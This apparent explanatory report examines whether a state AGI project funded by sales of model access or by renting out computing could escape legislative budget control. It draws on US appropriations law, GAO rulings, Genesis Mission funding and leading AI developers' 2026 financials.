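# Whether a Revenue-Earning State AGI Project Could Finance Itself Beyond Legislative Reach

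## What it would mean for a state AI project to finance itself

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A state AGI project would be a government-owned or government-directed body that builds the most capable general AI systems. Legislatures control public bodies largely through yearly appropriations, which are laws permitting a body to spend a sum of public money for a stated purpose. But an AGI project might also earn its own income. It could rent out its computing power or, as private AI companies already do, sell model access, meaning paid use of a model that stays on its owner's computers. If those sales, together with borrowing, covered its operations and investment, the project would be self-financing and would no longer need a yearly appropriation.

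No self-financing state AI project exists as of December 2026. Any account of how one would behave must be inferred from older public bodies that earned their own money, such as power agencies, toll authorities and state oil companies, and from the laws that govern public spending.

### The yearly vote

In the United States, the legislature's control over spending starts with a clause of the Constitution that lets money leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". In *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, Stiff (2020), writing as an attorney at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says this clause arguably matters more than the power to tax and spend. The Constitution gives the executive no separate purse, though another constitution could. Congress therefore holds what lawyers call the power of the purse, which is the power to grant, refuse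 or attach conditions to public money.

Congress normally controls spending in two steps. It first authorises a programme, which gives an agency a task, and then appropriates money for the task, fixing an amount, a purpose and a period. It can cut the sum, refuse it, or attach conditions, called riders, that direct the agency to spend in a particular way or forbid a particular use.

Officials also have to ask Congress for the next year's money. On 3 April, President Donald Trump sent Congress his request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its energy bill on 22 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. Committees hold hearings on such requests, where members can ask about much more than the sums. Lawmakers can question officials on other occasions too, as they did in July when they questioned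 the White House's senior science adviser over cuts to research, which Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

Much of the yearly vote's force comes from the fact that a one-year appropriation runs out if Congress does nothing, and the agency then has to stop making new commitments. If a standing law instead lets the agency fund itself by spending its own receipts, it keeps running when Congress does nothing. To restrain it, Congress has to pass a new law, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A president who supports the agency's work can therefore protect it with the backing of little more than a third of one chamber.

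The principle came out of a long quarrel over royal income. According to Paul Einzig's history of parliamentary finance, which Stiff follows, English kings before 1688 could mostly spend the income from their inherited land and rights without interference from Parliament. In the Bill of Rights of 1689, Parliament declared it illegal to raise money for the Crown without a parliamentary grant. But assemblies themselves granted much of the income that let rulers do without them. By the later eighteenth century the Crown's hereditary income had shrunk to almost nothing, but Parliament often granted revenues for a monarch's whole reign, so kings kept a good deal of practical independence. Historians contend that the Hanoverian kings even used the money to influence members of Parliament. In France the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, had granted the crown permanent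 revenues, and the Bourbon kings ruled from 1614 to 1789 without once calling it.

### Five powers under one name

People who call an agency "self-financing" usually don't distinguish between five powers: to earn money, to keep it, to spend it, to borrow against it, and to choose who decides. An agency can have some of these powers without the others.

A state project needs only permission to charge customers in order to earn revenue, but that revenue does not necessarily free it from annual appropriations. The US Department of Energy has been allowed for decades to sell isotopes, forms of chemical elements that hospitals and laboratories buy. It is the only federal body allowed to produce them for sale, and it is often one of the few suppliers in the world. Congress created a fund for the programme in the 1990 appropriations act and later stopped requiring it to charge full cost, according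 to the department's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Yet the programme still received $170 million in appropriations for fiscal 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

An agency that earns money may not be allowed to keep it. In the United States, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires officials to pay money they receive for the government into the Treasury unless Congress has provided otherwise. Even an agency that may keep its receipts may not be free to spend them, because a legislature can let the money build up in the agency's own account while capping how much the agency may draw each year or listing the purposes for which it may draw.

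Borrowing would matter a great deal to an AGI project, because a developer has to pay for data centres and training before it has a model to sell. US budget law treats authority to borrow as a form of permission to spend, so a federal agency needs a statute to borrow. But that statute may last for decades, and lenders will want promises about how the borrower behaves during that time.

Having its own money does not give a project the power to choose who decides, which covers appointments, terms of office and dismissal. A director whom the president can dismiss at any time is hardly independent, even if the project is well funded.

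### Independence from whom

An agency funded by appropriations depends on the executive as well as the legislature, because the executive handles the money after Congress approves it. Over the past year, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that puts this at about a fifth of the NSF's main research budget. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the executive's freedom to withhold money, but it evidently did not prevent this.

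Sales income would free a project from Congress's yearly funding vote, but it would do much less to free it from the president, who controls it by appointing and dismissing the people in charge. It could even strengthen the president's control. An agency head who needs Congress's money can resist a White House instruction by pointing out that Congress will not fund it, and a head with independent income loses that excuse. Conversely, commissioners who have fixed terms and protection from dismissal, but whose budget Congress still approves, depend on Congress for money and much less on the president.

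Self-financing matters for capture, the control of a public body by a narrow interest such as an industry, the body's own managers or the head of the executive. Having its own income might help a project withstand a company that lobbies Congress over the project's budget, but would not by itself protect the project from its managers or the president.

### What form a project could take

A government could house an AGI project in an ordinary department. The project would then start with only those of the five powers that Congress chose to give it, and its head would normally serve at the president's pleasure. A government corporation depends less on Congress's yearly funding vote. It is created by law to sell something, and that law commonly lets it keep its revenue and sometimes lets it borrow. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, is an American example.

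A state-controlled company is even further from legislative control. It earns, keeps, spends and borrows money under company law like any other firm, and the government acts through its shares, so control depends almost entirely on who votes those shares. The last possibility is an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which is funded by contributions from its member states. Each national parliament controls only its own country's contribution. If such a body funded itself from sales instead, parliaments would not have that control either.

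### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a state AI project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. It aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade by applying AI and advanced computing to research, and it had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Its stated pillars do not include building a general AI system.

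It also depends on Congress. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for an AI and quantum office at the department, and both chambers refused, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The House seems to have objected more to the office than to the spending. The request took the $1.2 billion from the department's Office of Science. The House bill gave the new office nothing and the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the president wanted, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. A Senate committee's draft capped Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million. In late November Congress had still not approved the money, and a stopgap law that expires on 11 December was funding the department at the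 previous year's level.

The effect on the mission's director, Darío Gil, is clear. After months of giving the committees demonstrations and technical help, he told Wilkinson, "I have no bigger priority in my life than Congress." He has also had to dispute reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Companies and other partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help. That is more than five times the Senate's ceiling, although the pledge covers the whole initiative and the ceiling applies to a single year. Gil still described the mission as limited by funding, and donated computing time does not pay salaries.

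### Government stakes in AI companies

Another route to a state AGI project would be for the government to buy or take part of a company that already has customers. On 5 June 2026, Trump said the government might take equity stakes in developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By early July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Anthropic and the White House had not held such talks at that point, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

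No details of the White House discussions were public as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The precedents it lists show how much the terms could vary. The Commerce Department put $8.9 billion into shares of the chipmaker Intel. In the sale of U.S. Steel, the government received a "golden share", which carries special rights such as a veto over major decisions. Such a share might give the government a great deal of influence without producing any income. A 5% holding might bring in dividends but little influence.

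Senator Bernie Sanders's much larger proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), reached the Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would require any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI business to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of the total. The company would double its share count, halving every existing owner's portion.

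The shares would go into a trust fund under a seven-member commission. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the leaders of the two chambers. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would vote the shares and place directors on company boards, with a mandate to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

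Under the bill, Congress would have to vote the money before the public received any payment, because 5% of the fund's value, less costs, is only "authorized to be appropriated" each year. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, describes a fund that pays out directly. Sanders estimated a first payment of about $1,000 per person, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders valued the fund at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, so 5% would be $350 billion. Since private owners of the other half would collect the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion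 a year.

S. 4825 therefore splits the five powers in an unusual way. Congress would keep control of the public's dividends, but the companies would go on earning, spending and borrowing without any vote in Congress. A commission strongly protected from the president would hold up to half the power on their boards. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that government directors with a common agenda, sitting on the boards of rival firms, could lead those firms to coordinate, even though the bill forbids it. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending in January 2027.

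### Protection or escape

People expect opposite things of a project with its own income. The hopeful view is that earnings protect expert work from politics. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor", yet its budget comes up every year, and other research agencies have fared worse. Liu (2026) reported in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the White House asked for $4.0 billion for the NSF for 2027, when the agency had been receiving about $8.8 billion. A laboratory with paying customers could plan despite such swings. Customers would also push it to make a good product, since they can leave if the product is poor.

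On the other view, earnings remove the last effective check on the project. James Madison called the power over the purse "the most complete and effectual weapon" that a constitution can give the people's representatives. Customers are a weak replacement because they judge price and performance, and have little reason to ask whether a project is safe, lawful, or serving the president's private ends. Courts and ordinary legislation would remain, but courts act slowly and the president can veto new legislation.

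The NSF's missing $1.4 billion is some evidence against both views. Congress appropriated the money and the executive withheld it, so the yearly vote gives Congress less control than Madison supposed. But Congress can block spending more easily than it can compel it, as it did when the White House asked for its AI and quantum office. With an AGI project, people worry most about situations in which a legislature would want to stop it, and an independent income would weaken the legislature most in those situations.

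## Could sales of model access pay for a frontier AI project?

A state AGI project could do without a yearly appropriation only if its sales covered both its running costs and the computers for its next model. Two sums show how close it would come:

*Surplus = revenue − cost of serving customers − research and training − staff − debt service − remittance*

*Outside money needed = investment − surplus*

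The remittance is the share of its earnings that a public enterprise must hand to the treasury. Investment mostly means data centres and the chips inside them. If the project's earnings don't cover its costs, including investment and the remittance, a legislature, lender or shareholder has to supply the difference and can usually ask for something in return. Once earnings cover these costs, the project can carry on without asking any of them.

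The cost of each computer should be counted only once. If a developer rents its computers, the rent is included in its serving and research costs, so it has little investment. If it builds its own, its running costs are lower but its investment is much larger.

### What the leading companies earn and spend

The newest full accounts from a leading developer are in Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the amended prospectus that the maker of the Claude models filed on 2 November 2026, before its first public sale of shares. The figures for the first half of the year supply most of the terms in the surplus formula. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Staff and all other costs exceeded the remaining sum of about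 $4.2 billion, leaving an operating loss of $693 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic nevertheless took in more cash than it spent. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in those six months, and its capital spending was $482 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). By this measure, it needed no outside money. But some of its costs, including the shares it gives employees, don't use cash. A government agency has no shares to give, so a state project that competed for the same researchers would have to pay them entirely in money.

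Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter and its operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donation charges and pay in shares, its operating margin was 15%. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that came from revaluing convertible notes.

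Anthropic could earn so much with so little capital spending because other companies had built the data centres. In exchange, it has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and spread over about two decades. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) noted that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments.

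Tully counted $630 billion in seven of Anthropic's computing contracts and found that the company cannot cancel 70% of that, or about $441 billion. Its customers, by contrast, were contractually bound in June to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and much of its revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concluded that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup what it has agreed to spend. So a developer can go half a year without needing outside money and still depend heavily on its suppliers.

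OpenAI is much further from covering its costs than Anthropic. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The gap in sales between the two companies is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

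OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Cash burn approximates the second sum, the money a developer must find from savings, lenders or investors. OpenAI forecasts that it will still burn $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. In February it told investors that its computing would cost around $600 billion. By July the figure was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

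### A state project with $68 billion in sales

Suppose a state project sold model access at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, equivalent to $68 billion a year, and kept 10%, 25% or 40% of sales as surplus before investment. The sales figure is generous, because a new public body would have to match a company with more than 11,900 customers each worth at least $100,000 a year. Anthropic's adjusted surplus of 15% is near the bottom of the assumed range, and OpenAI's is far below the range.

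Anthropic's $70 billion bill for the coming year can serve as an estimate of the cost of a frontier computing build-out. But part of that bill pays for the kind of rented computing already deducted when calculating a surplus. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter, or about $22 billion a year at that rate. Subtracting that leaves roughly $48 billion for new capacity, a fairer lower estimate.

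| Surplus before investment | Yearly surplus | Outside money needed if investment is $48 billion | Outside money needed if investment is $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.8 billion | $41.2 billion | $63.2 billion |
| 25% | $17.0 billion | $31.0 billion | $53.0 billion |
| 40% | $27.2 billion | $20.8 billion | $42.8 billion |

The project falls short in every case. Even with a 40% surplus and the cheaper build-out, it needs another $20.8 billion a year, more than twice what the House offered the Department of Energy's whole Office of Science for 2027. To cover $70 billion of investment by itself, it would need sales of $175 billion at a 40% surplus, $280 billion at 25% and $700 billion at 10%.

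Frontier AI projects may also get more expensive. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated that spending under OpenAI's known computing contracts will peak at $184 billion a year in 2031, according to the Chinese-language report *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The estimate assumes every contract goes ahead on schedule, and delays or cancellations would lower it.

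Borrowing could fill the gap for a while. In the middle case, the project has a surplus of $17 billion and a shortfall of $53 billion. If it borrowed the whole shortfall each year at 5% interest and sales stayed flat, the yearly interest would exceed the surplus after six years, before the project had repaid any of the debt. Loans make sense only if sales grow much faster than the cost of computing. A state project would probably borrow on better terms than OpenAI, which pays heavily for loans because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Lenders tend to assume that a government will rescue its own enterprise, which puts taxpayers at risk for debt they may never have voted for.

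Remitting revenue to the treasury would widen the gap. If the treasury took half of the $17 billion, the project would have to find another $8.5 billion elsewhere, and the legislature would have that much more to appropriate.

An outside funder has leverage over a project only when the project has to come back for more money. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It then raised $81.3 billion in its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and Dina's December article put the total at more than $100 billion. A project that received $100 billion at the start, with no time limit on spending it, could cover an annual shortfall of $53 billion for almost two years, or one of $31 billion for more than three. A legislature worried about its control should therefore scrutinize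 a large opening grant as closely as the project's right to sell model access.

### Monopoly, price cuts and secrecy

Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, while most of its other costs, such as research computing, did not depend on how much customers used. Small changes in price therefore have large effects on the surplus. If a state project with $68 billion of sales and a 25% surplus had to cut its prices by a quarter, and usage did not rise, it would lose $17 billion, its entire surplus. Usage would have to rise by about 42% to restore the surplus.

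Prices are already under pressure. Aggressive price cuts drove part of OpenAI's third-quarter growth. At Anthropic, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 5% of second-quarter revenue. Demand grew fast enough to offset the reduction, but Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

A government could try to protect its project with a legal monopoly, by forbidding anyone else to sell comparable models. If the project then raised prices by 20% and usage fell by 10%, revenue would rise to about $73.4 billion and the cost of serving customers would fall a little. The surplus would grow by about $6.5 billion, which would reduce the $53 billion shortfall only to about $46.5 billion. To close the shortfall through price alone, the project would have to raise prices by 78% without losing any usage.

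A monopoly in one country would also face foreign competition, because companies abroad could sell access over the internet. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be even harder to keep out, because customers can run them on their own machines and pay only for the computing. The project could not charge much more for anything an open-weight model can do than it costs to run that model. The United States once held a monopoly on enriching uranium for Western reactors and lost it when foreign suppliers appeared, even though enrichment plants are far harder to copy than a model file.

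If the monopoly did hold, it would work much like a tax on everyone who uses AI, paid straight to the project. Congress would have to create it by law, so the project would still need the legislature at the start. But the project could then keep charging the higher price without a yearly vote, and a president who liked the arrangement could veto its repeal. Private developers would lose their business under such a law and would fight it, which may be the more serious obstacle.

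Secrecy rules, by contrast, could reduce the project's income. A government might decide that the project's best model is too dangerous to sell because it could help someone design a weapon or break into computer systems. The project would still pay the full cost of training that model but could sell only an older one. If that halved its sales, it would lose $34 billion in revenue and save only about $5 billion in serving costs. The $29 billion difference exceeds even the 40% surplus in the example.

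How much revenue the project would lose by withholding its best model depends on the competition. Customers might pay well for the second-best model if the project had an effective monopoly, since they would have no better alternative. In an open market, they would switch to whoever sold the best one. A state project that took security seriously would therefore need either a monopoly or taxpayer funding. The need to sell would also give its managers a financial reason to argue that a doubtful model was safe to release. The project might offset part of the lost revenue by using its best model for its own research, where it could reduce staff costs.

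### When the customer is another agency

Government departments would be natural customers for a state project, especially for work too sensitive to send to a private company. But Congress appropriates their money. If it cut a department's AI budget, or attached a rider forbidding the department to buy from the project, the project's revenue would fall within a year.

The legislature's hold could be strong even if agencies accounted for a minority of sales. If they bought 30% of the project's $68 billion in sales and then stopped, revenue would fall by $20.4 billion and serving costs by about $3 billion, which would wipe out a 25% surplus.

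Congress would find that power awkward to use, however. Sales to dozens of departments would spread the project's money across many bills, in lines for software or services that few members read closely, instead of putting it in one appropriation that Congress could debate and cut. Congress might also be unable to stop paying without disrupting services its members value, such as benefit offices or military logistics that had come to rely on the project's models.

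The president could benefit most from sales to government departments. The White House could tell departments to buy from the project, which would move money that Congress had voted for other work into a body that Congress had declined to fund or had funded less generously. It could also let the project set a high price. The law limits some such transfers, but any account of how far a project finances itself should still treat these sales separately, because the project would record public spending as earnings.

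### Renting out computers instead

Instead of selling models, a government could rent its computers to companies that do, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent theirs to Anthropic. Rental income is steadier than income from selling models, because AI companies sign leases for years ahead and most of their own customers do not. Lenders also like to lend against income from long leases. Secrecy rules would matter less, since the government could earn rent without letting outsiders use its own best model.

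Renting out a machine earns less than using it to sell model access, though, as long as the business selling access does well. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, a project could earn $68 billion from model access with computing that would rent for about $33 billion. To earn the same amount from rent, it would need to rent out $68 billion worth of computing. It would have to pay for many more machines and could not train its own models on the ones it rented out, so renting out enough of them would leave the government with a data-centre business and no AGI project.

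The market for rented computing could also weaken. The Information has reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates are testing demand for chips from Nvidia, the main supplier. Moerdler expects little near-term trouble for the large cloud companies. He is more worried about specialist providers, which depend on expensive loans and continuous demand and could suffer once computing is no longer scarce. A state project that borrowed to build computing capacity for rent would be in much the same position, although it would have government backing.

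A state project that rented out computing capacity would have few customers, and some would be paying with investors' money. OpenAI can pay its computing providers more than it earns only because investors and lenders cover the difference. If they stopped, the state project would lose that rent. These customers would also be its competitors in building AGI, and a public body that depended on three or four of them for most of its income would find it hard to refuse them favours. The industry could capture it this way. Selling model access to a wider base of customers would make that less likely.

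### Raising the rest from members or shareholders

Sales at today's level would leave a state project short, but the missing money need not come from a legislature. Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, is the best-known case of governments building expensive technology together and charging for its use. Each member country named a telecommunications body to invest on its behalf. Under the operating agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share of the capital was based on its share of satellite use. Members whose share of use grew paid in more, and those whose share shrank got money back.

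The same bodies then paid charges for the circuits they used. Intelsat set the charges to cover its running costs, repay the members' capital and give them a return on it. Votes on its board were broadly proportional to investment shares, with a cap on the largest. So the heaviest users supplied the most money and had the most votes, and people making international telephone calls ultimately paid for the satellites.

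Parliaments had little direct part in funding Intelsat. Its American member was Comsat, a company that Congress created by law in 1962 but that raised its capital by selling shares. Many other members were national telephone monopolies with their own income. The arrangement depended on those monopolies, which could pass the charges on to callers who had no other choice. Members of an AGI project would be in a weaker position, because their citizens and companies could buy from a private developer. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors had entered its market.

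William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes on the governance of AGI, proposed in January 2026 that an international AGI project sell equity one training run at a time. Buyers could examine each model before paying for the next, instead of funding the whole effort at the start, when nobody knows whether it will work.

Capital would then get cheaper as the project succeeded. Suppose investors value the project at $200 billion before putting in the $50 billion that its first large run costs. They would own a fifth of it. If the model did well and the project's value rose to $1 trillion, it could raise $100 billion for the next run by selling only about 9%. After a failed run, it might have to sell a much larger share, or stop. Because a project that sells shares in stages has to keep returning to investors, they have something like the legislature's yearly vote, but they will judge the project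 mainly by what they expect to earn. If the buyers are governments, their parliaments may have to approve the early purchases. Later rounds would depend less on parliamentary approval if private investors were allowed in.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward a model closer to an ordinary company. A business, possibly an existing one, would develop AGI, and people, companies and governments around the world could buy shares in it. Its host country would regulate it. Intelsat's members contributed capital in proportion to their use, but anyone could invest in Bostrom's company, whether or not they bought its product. No parliament would have to vote for the money, so the host country's legislature would have to rely on ordinary law and taxes to control the company. Foreign investors would get a share of the profits and some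 votes, but much less protection against the host government, which could change the rules after they had invested.

Anthropic's listing shows how little control such investors may get. Its founders hold a special class of shares that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the public still bought shares worth tens of billions of dollars. Investors have more influence over a company the more it needs their money, and for a few weeks in November 2026 they seem to have wanted Anthropic's shares more than Anthropic needed any one of them. OpenAI was in a weaker position that autumn. It gave investors more time to join a reduced funding round of $20 billion, and two of them told the Financial Times that it might have to go public at a lower valuation than it had asked for.

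If investors were as eager to fund a state project as they are to fund Anthropic, the project could sell them non-voting shares. This would provide the capital it lacked in every case of the worked example without giving shareholders or the legislature a regular say. Whoever appointed the project's directors would keep control.

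## What US law does with money an agency earns

A state project could get money from customers and investors, but a US agency would also need permission to keep it. If a company paid a federal agency for model access, the agency would generally have to hand the full payment to the Treasury. Congress has made many exceptions to this rule, and some give agencies far more control over the money than others.

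### How the dollar reaches the Treasury

The Appropriations Clause limits how money leaves the Treasury but does not expressly require agencies to deposit money there. In 1875 the Supreme Court held that a court could return the proceeds of forfeited property to a pardoned man because the money had never entered the Treasury. According to Stiff, the Court appears never to have read the Constitution as requiring agencies to deposit what they receive in the Treasury. The law professor Kate Stith argues that "Treasury" should cover all money belonging to the United States, wherever it is, but the usual reading is narrower.

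Agencies once used this gap to keep large sums. In 1845 customs officers collected about $30.9 million in duties, paid about $26.3 million into the Treasury and kept the rest for expenses and other payments. They kept more than a tenth of what the federal government raised in a typical year. Congress responded in 1849 by passing the law now called the Miscellaneous Receipts Act.

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, now in the U.S. Code under *Custodians of money*, requires an official "receiving money for the Government from any source" to deposit it in the Treasury "as soon as practicable", usually within three days, and "without deduction for any charge or claim". An official who disobeys can lose their job and forfeit money they hold, but the Act carries no criminal penalty. Stiff notes that the forfeiture wording might cover the official's own salary or savings, although no court seems to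 have decided this.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress and gives legal opinions on it. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) explains that the deposit must go into the Treasury's general fund, not the agency's own account there. Only an appropriation can take the money out, so the Act keeps the executive dependent on Congress.

An agency that kept the dollar would also break the rule against augmentation, which means enlarging its budget with outside money or goods that Congress did not authorise. GAO and the courts infer this rule from several laws, mainly the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, because no single statute states it. Without the rule, agencies could add to their appropriations, and Congress could not limit a programme by restricting its funding.

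The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than is available in an appropriation or fund, or to commit the government before Congress has provided the money, unless another law allows it. An official who breaks the Act may be suspended without pay or dismissed. A knowing and wilful breach is a crime, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The agency must also report violations to the president and Congress. GAO describes the Act as the only fiscal statute with both civil and criminal penalties, but it appears that nobody has ever gone to prison under it.

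### Money the agency never touches

An agency could try to avoid the deposit rule by having a contractor collect the money and use it to pay the agency's bills. The doctrine of constructive receipt is meant to prevent this. It treats money as received by the government if the government controls how someone else uses it, even if no official ever handles it.

The closest precedent for an AI project is a uranium deal between the Energy Department and USEC, a company that had once been the government's own enrichment corporation. The department had supplied USEC with possibly contaminated uranium. In December 2004 the department agreed to transfer clean uranium to USEC, which would sell it and use the proceeds to decontaminate its own uranium and the department's. USEC sold about 900 metric tons for $62 million. The department conceded that it would have had to give the Treasury any cash it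 received from USEC, but argued that it had received none.

GAO's *Department of Energy--December 2004 Agreement with the United States Enrichment Corporation* (2006) rejected that argument. The department had approved the marketing plan, restricted how USEC could use the proceeds and kept a claim to any money left over. It had also described USEC as its "sales agent" in a memo. GAO told the department to move $62 million from its appropriation to the Treasury, or to ask Congress to approve the spending after the fact. If too little remained in the appropriation, the department would have to report a violation of the Antideficiency Act. An agency that spends money it should have deposited can later find that it has overspent its appropriation.

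After that finding, the department supplied USEC with uranium six more times between December 2009 and March 2011, in return for $194 million of cleanup work at a former enrichment plant in Ohio. GAO concluded in *Excess Uranium Inventories* (2011) that the department had violated the Miscellaneous Receipts Act again, and the department disagreed. GAO's opinions do not bind the executive branch. A court could settle such a dispute, but only if someone who could show a legal injury sued.

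The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive, takes a narrower view of constructive receipt than GAO. According to Just Security's *How to End the Shadow Budget*, the office accepts settlements in which the other side pays a third party, as long as the government keeps no control over the money after signing. GAO looks at how much influence the government has in practice. This difference has become more important as recent presidents have steered outside money through settlements and trade deals.

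Suppose the Energy Department settled a claim against a cloud company, and the company agreed to pay $50 million to a university laboratory helping to build the department's model. If the department had no say over the money after signing, the Justice Department's test might permit the deal. GAO would probably object, because the company would be paying for work that the department would otherwise have to fund.

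A private firm can keep its earnings if it is not performing a duty the law gives to an agency. In the 1990s, Network Solutions registered internet domain names under an agreement with the National Science Foundation and kept the fees. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the fees were not government money, because Congress had not given any agency the duty of registering domain names. GAO reached the opposite conclusion in 2004 about payments that the Small Business Administration had required lenders to make to a contractor, for reviews that the law required the agency itself to conduct.

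An agency might be able to let a company sell access to a government model on the same terms as Network Solutions, but the agency would earn nothing. If the company paid for the right to use the model, the payment would probably count as government money. In 1996 an appeals court held that fees travel agents paid for office space and exclusive rights at Defense Department sites were government money, though the department had wanted to put some of them into a fund for staff morale.

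### Payment in computing or services

A cloud company might prefer to pay for model access with computing. If it paid in computing credits, the law would probably treat them as cash. In 1948, GAO ruled that an agency that had accepted credits as payment for surplus electricity could not use them unless it moved an equal sum from its appropriation to the Treasury.

The Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to accept voluntary services, and GAO mostly applies that ban to free services instead of the rule against augmentation. GAO concedes that treating donated services differently from donated money is hard to defend, since a car owner saves the same amount whether a friend washes the car or pays for the wash.

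In 1991 GAO allowed private carriers to install computers at the Interstate Commerce Commission, their regulator, to give access to the rates they had filed electronically. But it advised the commission to make sure staff did not use the computers for other work, such as word processing. By the same reasoning, an agency legally required to test companies' models might accept their computers for testing, but could not use them to train its own model.

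GAO has also approved some arrangements in which an outside party works for the government without charge. In 2004 it let the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, use brokers who found offices for agencies and took their commission from landlords. GSA owed the brokers nothing and did not order any landlord to pay them. A reseller could perhaps market a government model on similar terms, earning commissions from customers, but the money customers paid for access would still belong to the Treasury.

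An agency can, however, sometimes pay its own suppliers in goods. In 2015 the Energy Department hired a contractor for about $334 million to dilute weapons-grade uranium, under a contract that let it pay in cash or low-enriched uranium. GAO's *U.S. Department of Energy—Uranium Down-Blending Services* (2022) found this lawful because a statute let the department "transfer" uranium for national security purposes as well as sell it, and because the department paid the contractor itself instead of arranging for someone else to pay. The department still needed an appropriation covering the full price when it signed the contract. As it delivered uranium, it had to release a matching amount of the money it had set aside.

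A law that let a state project transfer model access could work in the same way. The project could compensate a data centre's owner with access to its model instead of money. Each exchange would free appropriated money for another use until the appropriation expired. Legislators who wanted to prevent this might miss the provision, because it could depend on a single verb in a long bill.

### Ways out that need an act of Congress

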